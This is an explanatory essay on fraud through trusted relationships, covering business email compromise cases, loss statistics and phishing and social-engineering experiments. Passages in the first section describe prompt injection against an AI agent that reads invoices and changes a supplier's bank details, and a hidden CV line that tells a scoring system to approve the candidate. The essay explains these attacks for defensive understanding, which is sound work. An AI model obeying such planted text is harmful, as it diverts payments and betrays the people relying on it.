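# Manipulation through trusted people: how attackers exploit personal and working relationships, and what AI changes

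## How an attacker reaches someone through a person they trust

Social engineering is the use of deception to get money, information or access out of people. One definition in the *social engineering* entry of the security glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the attacker works "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". It is often quicker to exploit the trust someone already has in a colleague, supplier or manager than to build trust from nothing, because people at work routinely act on requests from such contacts without checking each one. The target is the person or organisation whose money, data or access the attacker ultimately wants. The trusted party is the person or organisation whose requests the target normally acts on without checking.

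Phishing is social engineering by message, usually email. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to its recipient. In lateral phishing, the attacker sends messages from a hijacked account to its owner's colleagues or contacts. Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which an attacker redirects a payment or obtains data with a message that seems to come from a business contact. The term now covers more than email. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), also counts schemes that use phone numbers and virtual meetings. Complainants reported about $3 billion in BEC losses to IC3 for 2025. According to IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, fraudsters have posed as executives, human resources staff, law firms and people in the property trade.

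### One change of bank details, four routes

Suppose a company buys parts from the same supplier every month. A thief contacts the clerk who pays the invoices, using the name of the supplier's account manager. The thief says that the supplier has changed banks and that the next payment should go to a new account, which the thief controls. The request seems ordinary to the clerk because suppliers do change banks.

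The simplest route is impersonation. The attacker writes to the clerk from an address that resembles the account manager's, and the account manager may hear of it only when the invoice goes unpaid. Carr Maloney's *Wire Fraud Schemes and Resulting Liability* (2019), a law firm's guide to who is liable after such a fraud in a property sale, mentions several clues that could alert the clerk, such as the sender's address, grammatical errors and an unexpected time zone. These clues can be slight, though. In a common version that the US Department of Justice has described, an intruder watches email traffic until a large payment is coming up and waits for the real parties to exchange payment instructions. The intruder then sends a follow-up that appears to come from the original sender, with the timing and subject the clerk expects.

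In an account takeover, the attacker writes from the account manager's real mailbox, so even the address is right. In one such case, before US District Judge Curtis L. Collier, a third party hacked the seller's email account during a commercial-vehicle sale and sent the buyer false wiring instructions, and the buyer paid. The account manager is still innocent, though somebody may have been careless with a password. The clerk could notice something wrong only in the request itself, perhaps a bank in an odd place or a phrase the account manager would never use. Replying to ask whether the message is genuine doesn't help, because the attacker reads the reply.

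In a good-faith relay, the attacker deceives the account manager, who unknowingly passes the deception on to the clerk. For instance, the attacker might pose as the supplier's own finance department and send the account manager new bank details, which the account manager forwards in the belief that they are correct. The attacker never writes to the clerk, who receives a sincere message from a real sender with a secure mailbox. An independent check means confirming a request through a channel the requester did not supply and does not control. Even this can fail if the clerk rings the account manager, who will honestly confirm the details. The call has to reach someone who knows at first hand where the supplier banks.

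A property sale in Kansas shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether a trusted person passed on an attacker's message or the attacker impersonated them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Bain et al v. Continental Title Holding Company, Inc. et al* (2018), a thief used lookalike addresses to enter the emails about the sale, and the buyer, Jerry Bain, wired $196,622.67 to the thief's account. The seller's agent had received the false wiring instructions and admitted trying to forward them to Bain at 11:48 one morning, but her email went to a lookalike of his address. Six minutes later, Bain received the instructions from what appeared to be her real address. She denied sending that second email. She may have passed on the instructions in good faith, or the thief may have taken over her account or forged her address. Bain testified that she also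 confirmed by telephone that he should wire the money before closing, but the defence pointed to phone records showing no call to her after the instructions went out. The jury put 85% of the fault on the agent and 15% on Bain. She had conceded that she never verified the instructions, even though they gave an incomplete, out-of-area address for the bank.

The newest route can work without deceiving anyone. An AI agent is software, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching, writing or paying. A delegated agent reads, writes or pays on a person's behalf, using that person's accounts. Suppose the clerk's employer lets such an agent read incoming invoices and keep the supplier records up to date. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a document the agent will read, and the agent treats it as an instruction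 and changes the supplier's bank details. Neither the clerk nor the account manager has done anything wrong or believed anything false. Unless the agent has to ask for approval, the only sign the clerk could notice is the changed record, probably after the money has gone. If the compromised agent belongs to the supplier instead, the clerk receives a message from the supplier's real account, as in an account takeover, though nobody has stolen a password.

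### Why the clerk believes the message

In *When to believe lies*, Timothy Levine describes his truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers doubt, and that most of the time they do not even consider the possibility of deceit. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deception and autism, breaks the process into steps. A strong enough trigger makes the recipient suspicious, and they temporarily set the default aside and examine the message. If their suspicion then falls short of a threshold, they return to believing. A message about new bank details may never raise suspicion if it comes from a familiar contact.

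Levine thinks believing people by default is mostly worthwhile, because people are usually honest and assessing every piece of incoming information would be an "unthinkable burden". He argues from a thought experiment and doesn't estimate the size of that burden. Research on how well people assess information when they try gives some idea of it.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard source, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. Without aids or training, people correctly sorted lies from truths about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Levine uses "truth bias" for the tendency to judge statements honest regardless of the facts, and "veracity effect" for the resulting gap in accuracy.

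Most of the experiments used half lies and half truths, which no accounts department does. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes a simple model, developed with Hee Sun Park, for other mixtures:

overall accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

When truths and lies are equally common, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. If, for illustration, only 10 payment requests in 1,000 are false, overall accuracy rises to about 61%. But a clerk who judged as the people in these experiments did would catch about five of the ten false requests and wrongly suspect some 386 of the 990 honest ones, which is too many for a business to operate. Real clerks have no experimenter warning them to expect lies, so they presumably suspect far fewer requests and miss more of the false ones.

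Telling people to be more suspicious mostly replaces one kind of error with another. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges who caught more lies also doubted more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo attribute the differences between studies largely to how readily people call something a lie, and much less to how well they tell lies from truths.

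The 54% figure is good evidence that people are poor at judging a stranger's honesty from their manner, but it doesn't measure a clerk's chance of spotting a forged email from a supplier. Bond and DePaulo excluded every study in which the liar and the judge already knew each other, which is the situation an attacker exploits by going through a trusted person. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, and only 22 of the 384 groups of judges worked in a medium other than video, sound or both. The clerk might do better than 54%, because they know how the account manager writes, or worse, because they aren't looking for a forgery.

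Researchers also disagree about why truth bias exists. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, point to a rival account in which people who lack reliable cues make an educated guess of "honest" because most communication is honest. They report that people made to feel distrustful judged both truths and lies less accurately, and they had proposed that this happens partly because distrust leads people to rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, finds that explanation implausible because, he argues, the usual cues are uninformative and relying on them should not lower accuracy. The dispute makes little difference for the clerk, since both accounts predict belief when an ordinary request comes from a familiar name.

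In some settings, however, people do not believe by default. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people judging information online more often rejected true items than accepted false ones. If that finding holds up, attackers have good reason to go through someone the target knows, because people still have a strong tendency to believe their contacts.

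Levine notes that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, from evidence or a confession, and very few by watching the speaker. He also reports a "probing effect", in which hearing someone questioned makes observers more inclined to believe that person but no better at judging whether they are lying, although well-chosen questions can help. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a false statement is not a lie if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive, so even a perfect lie detector would not catch a false message that someone like the account manager passes on in good faith.

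### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program in the clerk's position is called a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

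Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It carried authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and although no part of the system was broken in the usual sense, the compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply one for it.

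A clerk is a deputy in much the same way. The employer gives the clerk authority to make payments, but the information about where to send them comes from outside, so an attacker who controls that information can use the clerk's authority. An account manager who passes on an attacker's message in good faith is also a deputy, and lets the attacker use the supplier's good name. The analogy is imperfect because the clerk, unlike Hardy's compiler, can stop and ask someone.

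The confused deputy comparison fits AI agents more closely. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the owner's instructions from the material the owner wanted it to read. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the application. Designers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make a language model less likely to go wrong and less harmful when it does. He endorses a rule, taken from an online exchange between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text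 it is processing. An agent reading a supplier's invoice would then have no power over the payment records, because the supplier has none.

Ordinary gullibility is a separate weakness. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that language models judged statements true more often than people do, whether or not the statements were true. Reasoning models did this less than other models. The models tested, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1, are now well out of date.

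### How much the helper knows

An insider is someone who already has authorised access to an organisation's systems, money or information. An unintentional insider causes harm without meaning to, as a deceived clerk does, or an employee who relays a false request in good faith. Other cases fall between innocence and treachery, and the FBI's guidance on money mules, people who move money for criminals, helps distinguish them.

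IC3's *Money Mules* divides mules into three groups by how much they know. Unwitting mules do not know that a crime is under way, and typically believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind to them, and may keep opening accounts after a bank has cautioned them. Complicit mules know their role, and some recruit others. According to IC3, witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, so a person can move from one group to another during a single scheme without ever clearly deciding to join it.

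The same scale applies to the account manager who forwards new bank details. Only one who is unwitting is a good-faith relay; one who has noticed several odd things and prefers not to ask is half-knowing, and one who takes a cut is an accomplice. Carelessness is a separate question from knowledge. The claim against the agent in the Kansas case was negligent misrepresentation, so the jury had to decide whether she had taken reasonable care, not whether she knew of the fraud. IC3 warns that mules can face prosecution "even if unwitting".

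### What the evidence can measure

Fraud records measure money lost and depend on victims noticing and reporting the fraud. Lookalike addresses and hijacked accounts are both recorded as business email compromise (BEC), so it is hard to tell from the totals which route attackers took. Social-engineering penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to deceive staff into giving access, measure how often staff comply under conditions the testers chose. Simulated phishing campaigns usually count clicks, but someone who clicks a link may not go on to make a payment. Tests of AI agents count how often an agent carries out a planted instruction, which depends heavily on the model and the tools it has.

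Case histories are the best source on who believed what, and why. They cannot be used to estimate how often these attacks happen or succeed, because cases reach a court or an investigator only after something has gone wrong and somebody has complained. They can also leave the central fact uncertain. In the Kansas case, the finding on who sent the 11:54 email depended on whether the jury believed the agent.

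## Fraud records on business email compromise

Business email compromise (BEC) usually follows the same course. The thieves get into a mailbox or imitate one, read what correspondence they can, wait until a payment is due, change the account it goes to, and move the money on before anyone misses it. Nearly every stage depends on someone trusting another party, and that party changes along the way.

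### From a stolen password to a stolen payment

Many cases begin with a stolen login. According to IC3's *Cyber Criminals Conduct Business Email Compromise through Exploitation of Cloud-Based Email Services*, one of the most effective kinds of BEC starts with a phishing email that imitates the victim's email provider and collects their password. The first trusted party that the attacker impersonates is therefore often the email provider, and the employee who gives up the password may have nothing to do with payments. Between January 2014 and October 2019, complainants reported losing more than $2.1 billion to BEC scams that used two popular cloud email services. A thief can instead register an address that resembles the supplier's, but then can't see the real correspondence.

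Once inside a mailbox, the thief looks for evidence of payments. IC3 says that criminals often set rules to delete key messages and may have the account's mail forwarded to an address outside the company. At this stage the account is useful mainly because it can show who owes money to whom, when it is due, who approves it and how these people write to each other.

The thief then needs a suitable moment, such as a property sale, when a buyer expects to send a large sum around a known date, often to people they have never dealt with. IC3's 2023 notice *Business Email Compromise* reported that BEC complaints connected with real estate rose in 2022. The trusted parties in these cases are the estate agents, lawyers and title companies (the firms that handle the closing of a sale). The FBI reports that in August 2025, people closing on a home wired more than $449,000 after someone posing as their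 attorneys emailed them. If no payment is due, a thief can invent one by posing as an executive. IC3 describes criminals who use the executive's authority to press staff into acting quickly or secretly. An employee who has agreed to keep a transfer secret is unlikely to ask a colleague about it.

The thief usually tells a small lie, posing as a vendor or customer and asking for a pending or future payment to go to a different account. The goods and the debt are real, so a clerk who compares the invoice with the order will find nothing wrong. Some thieves want information instead, such as employees' tax forms, or personal details that IC3 says can help them break into other accounts.

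Finally, the thief may use another deceived person to receive the money. In March 2025, according to the FBI, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received a message from the "title company" with instructions to wire over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner seems to have been an unwitting money mule who had fallen for an overpayment scam, in which someone receives money, keeps part of it and passes on the rest as instructed. The owner had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The following month, investigators found that the same account had received more than $6 million from a city government office in Oregon, whose bank then recalled the transfer.

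IC3's 2023 notice also drew attention to stolen money going straight to cryptocurrency exchanges. However, BEC complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for less than 3% of the losses in the FBI's 2025 figures.

The thief may still control the original mailbox after the fraud. IC3 says that criminals frequently use the mailbox's address book to find new people to phish, so one compromised account can lead to several victims in the same industry.

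### Evaldas Rimasauskas and the second Quanta

Between 2013 and 2015, Facebook and Google sent more than $120 million to a fraudster, thinking they were paying the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta Computer. CyberScoop reported that Quanta built servers and other components for both companies.

The fullest account of the scheme is *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (2019), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Evaldas Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the same name as the manufacturer that supplied the two American companies, and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees and agents of the American companies then received emails telling them to send what they owed the manufacturer to those accounts. The emails appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff, but the addresses had no connection to it. Both companies regularly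 did multimillion-dollar business with the manufacturer, so the requests came within an established relationship and concerned money the companies actually owed.

Prosecutors did not name the companies. Fortune (2017) reported that Quanta had confirmed it was the supplier. Google sent over $23 million and Facebook nearly $100 million, according to court documents cited in *Lithuanian man pleads guilty in $100M internet fraud case* (2019).

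Rimasauskas went further than thieves who only imitate an email address. He registered a real company under the name of the supplier, Quanta, so an employee who compared the name on the new bank account with the name on the contract would have found that they matched. To satisfy banks that might have questioned such large deposits, he supplied forged invoices, contracts and letters. These bore false corporate stamps and appeared to be signed by executives and agents of the victim companies, which were Quanta's customers. He had the money wired on quickly to accounts in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong.

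Lithuanian police arrested him in March 2017. In *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York listed one charge of wire fraud, three of money laundering and one of aggravated identity theft, and noted that the victims had already recovered much of the money. Lithuania extradited him that August. He pleaded guilty to the wire fraud charge in March 2019, as the same office announced in *Lithuanian Man Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud*. That December, Judge George Daniels sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution.

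Prosecutors described only impersonation and did not allege that anyone had broken into a mailbox at Quanta, Facebook or Google. A call to a known contact at Quanta would therefore very probably have exposed the fraud. The bank locations were also a clue, because a Taiwanese supplier appeared to be asking for payment in Latvia and Cyprus. The false instructions in the Kansas property case similarly named a bank outside the area. Claims Journal's *Fraudster Admits Scamming $100M from Facebook and Google* (2019) mentions co-conspirators whom prosecutors did not identify. In their announcements, prosecutors also did not explain who wrote the emails, how the thieves knew what each company owed, or how the fraud came to light.

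### What the complaints add up to

The Rimasauskas case is famous partly because of its size, so it is a poor guide to typical BEC fraud. The FBI's complaint figures are the broadest record available. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | about $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | about $129,000 |
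| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

From 2024 to 2025, BEC complaints rose by about 16% and BEC losses by about 10%. BEC made up only about 2.5% of all complaints to IC3 in 2025 but nearly 15% of the money lost, second only to investment fraud. Its share of the money lost fell from 2024 because losses from all types of crime rose by 26%. Only 135 of the BEC complaints in 2025 mentioned AI.

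The average loss is misleading because a few thefts are very large. Simpson and Moore (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise*, analysed 7,925 attempted thefts totalling $1.36 billion, using anonymised records of all the BEC reports that IC3 received from 1 January to 27 September 2017. Thieves succeeded in 4,166 of these attempts and took about $480 million. The mean loss per successful theft was roughly $115,000, but the median was $35,000.

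Thefts of $10,000 to $100,000 made up 60% of successful thefts but about 20% of the money stolen. Thefts of $100,000 to $1 million made up another 20% of successful thefts and 47% of the money. The 1.4% of thefts that exceeded $1 million accounted for 31% of the money. Simpson and Moore tried to fit four standard statistical distributions to the losses, and none matched.

The yearly totals are hard to interpret when losses vary this much. The amount Rimasauskas stole would have equalled a quarter of the total lost in all 4,166 successful thefts. Reported BEC losses rose by about $276 million from 2024 to 2025, and three thefts as large as his would more than account for the increase. The rise in the number of complaints is somewhat better evidence that BEC became more common, although more victims could also have decided to report it.

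How often people see through a BEC is unknown, and it can't be worked out from complaints to the FBI. Simpson and Moore found that 52.5% of attempts succeeded, but that figure is based on the amount the thieves tried to take and the amount the victim lost and did not recover. If a clerk believed the message and paid, and the bank then got all the money back, the case counts as a failure even though the deception worked. A clerk who spots a false request and deletes it will rarely tell the FBI. Simpson and Moore also excluded 4,274 reports, about a third of those they received, because the amounts attempted and stolen were both missing or zero. Some of these were presumably attempts that somebody recognised in time.

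Victims lost money 77% of the time when the receiving bank was in another country, compared with 56% when it was in the same country. Rimasauskas quickly transferred money through half a dozen places, which fits that pattern.

Attempted thefts also explain why some published totals are so much larger than the FBI's annual figures. The Better Business Bureau's *Business Email Compromise Scam Full Study* says that thieves had taken $3 billion since 2016 and tried to take another $23 billion. IC3's notices give worldwide "exposed losses", which include attempts and are therefore much larger than the amount stolen. Exposed losses rose by 17% between December 2021 and December 2022.

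Victims who don't report cause errors in the other direction, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many there are. Simpson and Moore suspect that larger and more sophisticated companies are more likely to know about IC3, and that some victims don't report because they want to protect their reputation. If small firms report less often, the typical BEC loss may be smaller than the complaints suggest, although the true total must be higher.

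The complaints contain little information about which route the attacker took. IC3's analysts give each complaint a single crime type. The FBI has separate categories for BEC, phishing and real estate fraud, so a fraud that began with a stolen password and used a false message about a house purchase could plausibly belong in any of them. The BEC category does not distinguish between routes, and many victims, like the buyer in Kansas, could not have said for certain which one the attacker used.

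### Hijacked accounts inside organisations

For *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) worked with Barracuda Networks, an email security company. They looked for lateral phishing in 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They chose 23 of the organisations because someone there had already reported an attack, and picked the other 69 at random from Barracuda's customers. Users and administrators reported some of the attacks. The researchers found the rest by using software to flag emails with rarely visited links, large or unusual groups of recipients and typical phishing phrases, then checking those emails by hand.

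The researchers found 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. These accounts had sent phishing emails to 101,276 people, of whom 41,740 worked at the same organisation as the account's owner. Of the 69 randomly chosen organisations, ten (about 14%) had at least one attack in the seven months. The researchers grouped the emails into 180 incidents, counting all the messages one account sent under one subject line as a single incident. Only the software found 77 of these, which nobody had reported. Records based on reports can therefore miss many incidents, even at organisations that a security company is monitoring.

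Most of these attackers apparently wanted more passwords. Nearly all the emails contained a malicious link, and the recent links that Barracuda's staff could safely follow led to imitations of the Office 365 login page. Only 40 emails, from 12 accounts, contained a false wire transfer or a malicious attachment. The study therefore mostly covers the first stage of a BEC, in which attackers collect accounts, and provides little information about stolen payments.

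Ho and colleagues could not see whether a recipient had typed in a password, so they inferred success from what happened next. They counted a first account as having compromised a second when four things were true:

- The owner of the second account had received a phishing email from the first.
- The second account later sent phishing emails of its own.
- Something connected the two attacks. Either they used the same subject line or the same web domain, or the second owner had replied in a way that suggested they had been fooled.
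- The second attack began within two days of the first email's arrival, or else the messages were identical or their links almost identical in structure.

By this test, 17 of the 154 accounts led to at least 23 others, which gives the figure of 11%. This is a lower bound because the second condition excludes cases where the attacker quietly read the second account's mail or used it to steal a payment. The researchers also could not see accounts taken over at outside organisations, where more than half of the recipients were. The figure could be too high if an attacker broke into both accounts separately, but this is less likely because the test required the second owner to have recently received the first email.

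Even so, very few of the people who received these messages seem to have been fooled. Ho and colleagues estimate that attackers hijacked one new account for every 542 colleagues they contacted, but they call this figure a median in the text and an average in a table. It probably covers only the 17 successful accounts, because a median across all 154 would be zero. Dividing all 41,740 colleagues by the 23 new accounts gives about one in 1,800. The most efficient attacker hijacked one account for every 26 colleagues contacted. All of these rates are probably too low, for the same reasons that the 11% is. But they help to explain why 94% of the attackers wrote to more than 100 people, although each extra recipient might raise the alarm.

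Ho and colleagues couldn't measure how much the familiar name helped, because they had no comparison group that received the same messages from a stranger. It may have helped a lot despite these low success rates, since many recipients presumably never opened the email.

Each attacker controlled a real mailbox, with information about what its owner was working on and with whom. Yet only 13 of the 180 incidents (7%) used content that depended on specific details about the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed the recipient by name. Most of the messages were about a shared document or a supposed problem with the recipient's account, and would have worked equally well at another company.

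The attackers used relationships more when choosing recipients. Of the 154 accounts, 44 sent phishing emails to at least a third of the people their owners had recently written to. But 63 sent them mostly to people with no close connection to the owner, and 39 sent them to colleagues across the organisation, whether or not the owner knew them. Two targeted other organisations in the same industry, and the remaining six fitted no clear pattern.

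Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. Recipients replied to 107 of the accounts, and in 27 cases the attacker wrote back to assure a doubtful recipient that the email was genuine, so replying to a message is a risky way to check it. Thirty attackers deleted phishing emails or the replies to them within 30 seconds, apparently to keep the owner from noticing. Altogether, 31% of the attackers did at least one of these things. More than 80% of the incidents fell within the hours when the owner normally sent email, so the time of an email would seldom have given the attacker away.

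The study probably understates how often attackers tailor their messages. The detection software looked for emails with many recipients, and users report only the attacks they recognise. An attacker who read a mailbox carefully and sent one well-judged message to one customer could have gone undetected by both. That is much closer to the BEC that IC3 describes, in which criminals search the mailbox for transactions. The study and IC3's description are compatible if many attackers collect accounts in bulk and a smaller number exploit them carefully, but neither source shows how many attackers do each.

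Ho and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the generic messages and say that they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Simple messages may have worked well enough that tailoring them to the relationships in each mailbox was not worth the extra time. Or ordinary phishers may have moved to hijacked accounts because better filters and warier users had made it harder to succeed from outside, in which case they may have valued the accounts mainly for getting their email delivered. In 2018 a person had to read the correspondence and write each message. If the first explanation is right, tailoring may become worth the time if software can do both.

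## Tests in which researchers deceive staff and students

Researchers who run a deception themselves know exactly who they approached, including those who saw through it, and can change one feature of the request at a time. But they also choose the lure, the people and the definition of success, and the results depend heavily on those choices.

### A friend's name on the email

In *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues measured how much more likely students were to fall for a phishing email when it appeared to come from a friend. They collected tens of thousands of friendships from public social network sites and picked out those between students at Indiana University. In April 2005 they emailed students aged 18 to 24, forging a friend's name and address as the sender. The email linked to a page that asked for the student's university password, though its web address was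 clearly outside the university. To count only valid passwords, the researchers checked each one against the university's login service, without storing it. A control group got the same email from an invented person with a university address.

Of the 487 students who got a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password. In the control group, whose messages came from an invented sender with an address at the students' university, 15 of 94 (16%) did. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but the small control group makes the ratio of 4.5 imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 7.2. Jagatic and colleagues suspect that the university address helped, in which case a complete outsider would have fooled fewer than 16%.

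The researchers wanted typical phishing victims, so they picked people according to how much they had disclosed about themselves online, and the 72% therefore does not describe students in general. This selection matters less for the comparison between friend and stranger, provided the researchers chose both groups in the same way.

The friend's name had the largest effect among science students. None of the 17 in the control group entered a password, but 77 of the 96 whose message appeared to come from a friend did. Men were deceived more often by a message from a woman (68%) than by one from a man (53%), while the sender's sex made almost no difference for women.

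A third group was meant to receive a message that a friend appeared to have forwarded from a circle of friends. Because of a coding error, each recipient instead got a message that they themselves had supposedly written. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords, which shows that many recipients complied with a message that made little sense. The result is not a reliable measure of how people respond to forwarded messages, which were the closest thing in the experiment to a message relayed in good faith.

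Anyone could see from the address bar that the page did not belong to the university. Students who entered a password saw a message that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. Some came back and entered it dozens of times. This fits Levine's account of belief by default, in which a clue helps only if something prompts the recipient to look for it.

Jagatic and colleagues technically tested impersonation, since they never entered anyone's mailbox. But they forged the friend's real address instead of using a lookalike, so the attack would have looked like an account takeover to the recipient.

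### Why 72% and one in 542 can both be true

Ho and colleagues studied hijacked work accounts and estimated that attackers gained one new account for every 542 coworkers they contacted, a rate of less than 0.2%. The Indiana figure is nearly 400 times higher.

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Jagatic and colleagues counted every valid password, while Ho and colleagues counted only hijacked accounts that were then used to send more phishing emails. If attackers used one stolen password in twenty this way (an illustrative figure), one newly hijacked account per 542 colleagues would mean that nearly 4% of them had given up a password.

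The lures also differed. Most of the hijacked accounts sent generic messages, and about two-thirds did not target people close to the owner. For many recipients, the fair comparison is with the 16% who believed a stranger from their own university.

The participants also differed. The field study covered employees in 2018, who had probably seen a good deal of phishing and whose employers paid for email security. The students were young, chosen for their openness online, and tested in 2005. Their university's security office had also helped to prepare the experiment and had no reason to shut the page down. Removing the page quickly would have had only a limited effect, however, because 70% of the successful logins came within the first twelve hours.

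The Indiana result is therefore better evidence of how much a personal relationship can make someone less cautious, while the field rate better shows what an attacker gains by mailing a whole address book. Neither figure measures how likely a clerk is to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account.

### Strangers who ask for keys and software

Jan-Willem Bullée, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, tested what staff would do for strangers. His results show how readily staff comply with an ordinary workplace request when the attacker has no relationship to exploit.

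In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Some employees had received a warning about social engineering beforehand, and 37.0% of them handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. Some employees gave away a whole bunch of keys, including those to their home and car, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

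In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students phone 48 academic staff, tell them that their computers were sending out spam, and try to persuade them to download and run a harmless program that would supposedly fix the problem. Of the 26 people who had not been warned, 12 (46%) complied. Only one of the 11 people warned a week earlier complied (9%), but six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier did (55%).

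Bullée's thesis contains larger samples for both experiments, which the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) summarises.

| Request | People | Complied, unwarned | Complied, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office keys, journal article | 118 | 62.5% | 37.0% |
| Office keys, thesis | 162 | 58.6% | 37.0% |
| Software by phone, conference paper | 48 | 46% | 9% after one week, 55% after two |
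| Software by phone, thesis | 92 | 40% | 17.2% |

The two results for keys are not independent. In both samples, the percentage of warned employees who gave up their keys fits 17 of 46, so the thesis seems to have added 44 unwarned people and no warned ones. The warning still made a worthwhile difference, but more than a third of the people who received it gave their keys to a stranger.

The phone experiment's striking finding that the warning's effect faded quickly rests on very little evidence. With 11 people in a group, one person changes the rate by nine percentage points. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 41% for the one-week group, and from 23% to 83% for the two-week group. Bullée and colleagues report that if the warning had no effect, there would be a 3% probability of a difference as large as the one between the unwarned and one-week groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits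 small groups better, gives about 6%.

Two features of the design also weaken the result. The researchers warned whole departments at a time, and there were only nine research groups, so a single cautious department could have produced much of the effect. They also counted anyone who did not remember the warning as unwarned. This left only people who remembered the leaflet in the warned groups, which probably exaggerates the one-week effect.

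The 11 people in the two-week result did remember the leaflet. It had come with a card holder that told them to "Verify all requests", but six of them still ran the program. Bullée and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the warning applied to others, or that it was too abstract to come to mind during a call. If either is right, testing what staff remember from their training would reveal little about what they will do. Later trials of staff training, with thousands of participants, give a much firmer basis for judging how long such effects last.

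In Bullée's third experiment, described in *Spear phishing in organisations explained*, 593 employees received an email asking for personal information, half of them with a personalised opening. About 19% complied with the generic version, close to the 16% for strangers at Indiana, and 29% complied with the personalised one. Using the recipient's name added about ten percentage points, whereas using a friend's name as the sender added 56 at Indiana. The two studies asked for different things, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but they suggest that knowing whom the recipient trusts helps an attacker much more than knowing the recipient's name.

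### Claimed authority and the chance to ask a colleague

About half of the visitors who asked employees for their office keys claimed some authority, and Bullée and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to whether employees handed them over. But each group had roughly 59 employees, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points.

Other evidence points the other way. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* analysed nine simulated spear phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees, and found that signs of authority in an email made people more likely to click. But there were only nine emails, and they may have differed in other ways that mattered. Clicking a link is also a smaller step than handing over a key. In an earlier test mentioned in the published version of *Social Phishing*, 80% of 400 cadets at the West Point military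 academy followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. The message didn't use a friend's name, but the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the colonel's rank and how much from the cadets' strong interest in their grades.

Attackers seem to believe that appeals to authority work. *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (Bullée et al., 2018) examined 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers and found that authority was by far the most common principle of persuasion. The scenarios describe successful attacks, so they cannot show whether authority fails less often than other principles.

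In a famous 1966 test of obedience to authority, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man ring 22 hospital nurses, one at a time, on their evening shifts. The details here come from *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards (KarenL78, 2017). The caller said he was a Dr Smith, whom none of the nurses knew, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug, although the label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 mg. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the form later. The drug was a harmless dummy, and 21 of the nurses began to carry out the order before the researchers stopped them.

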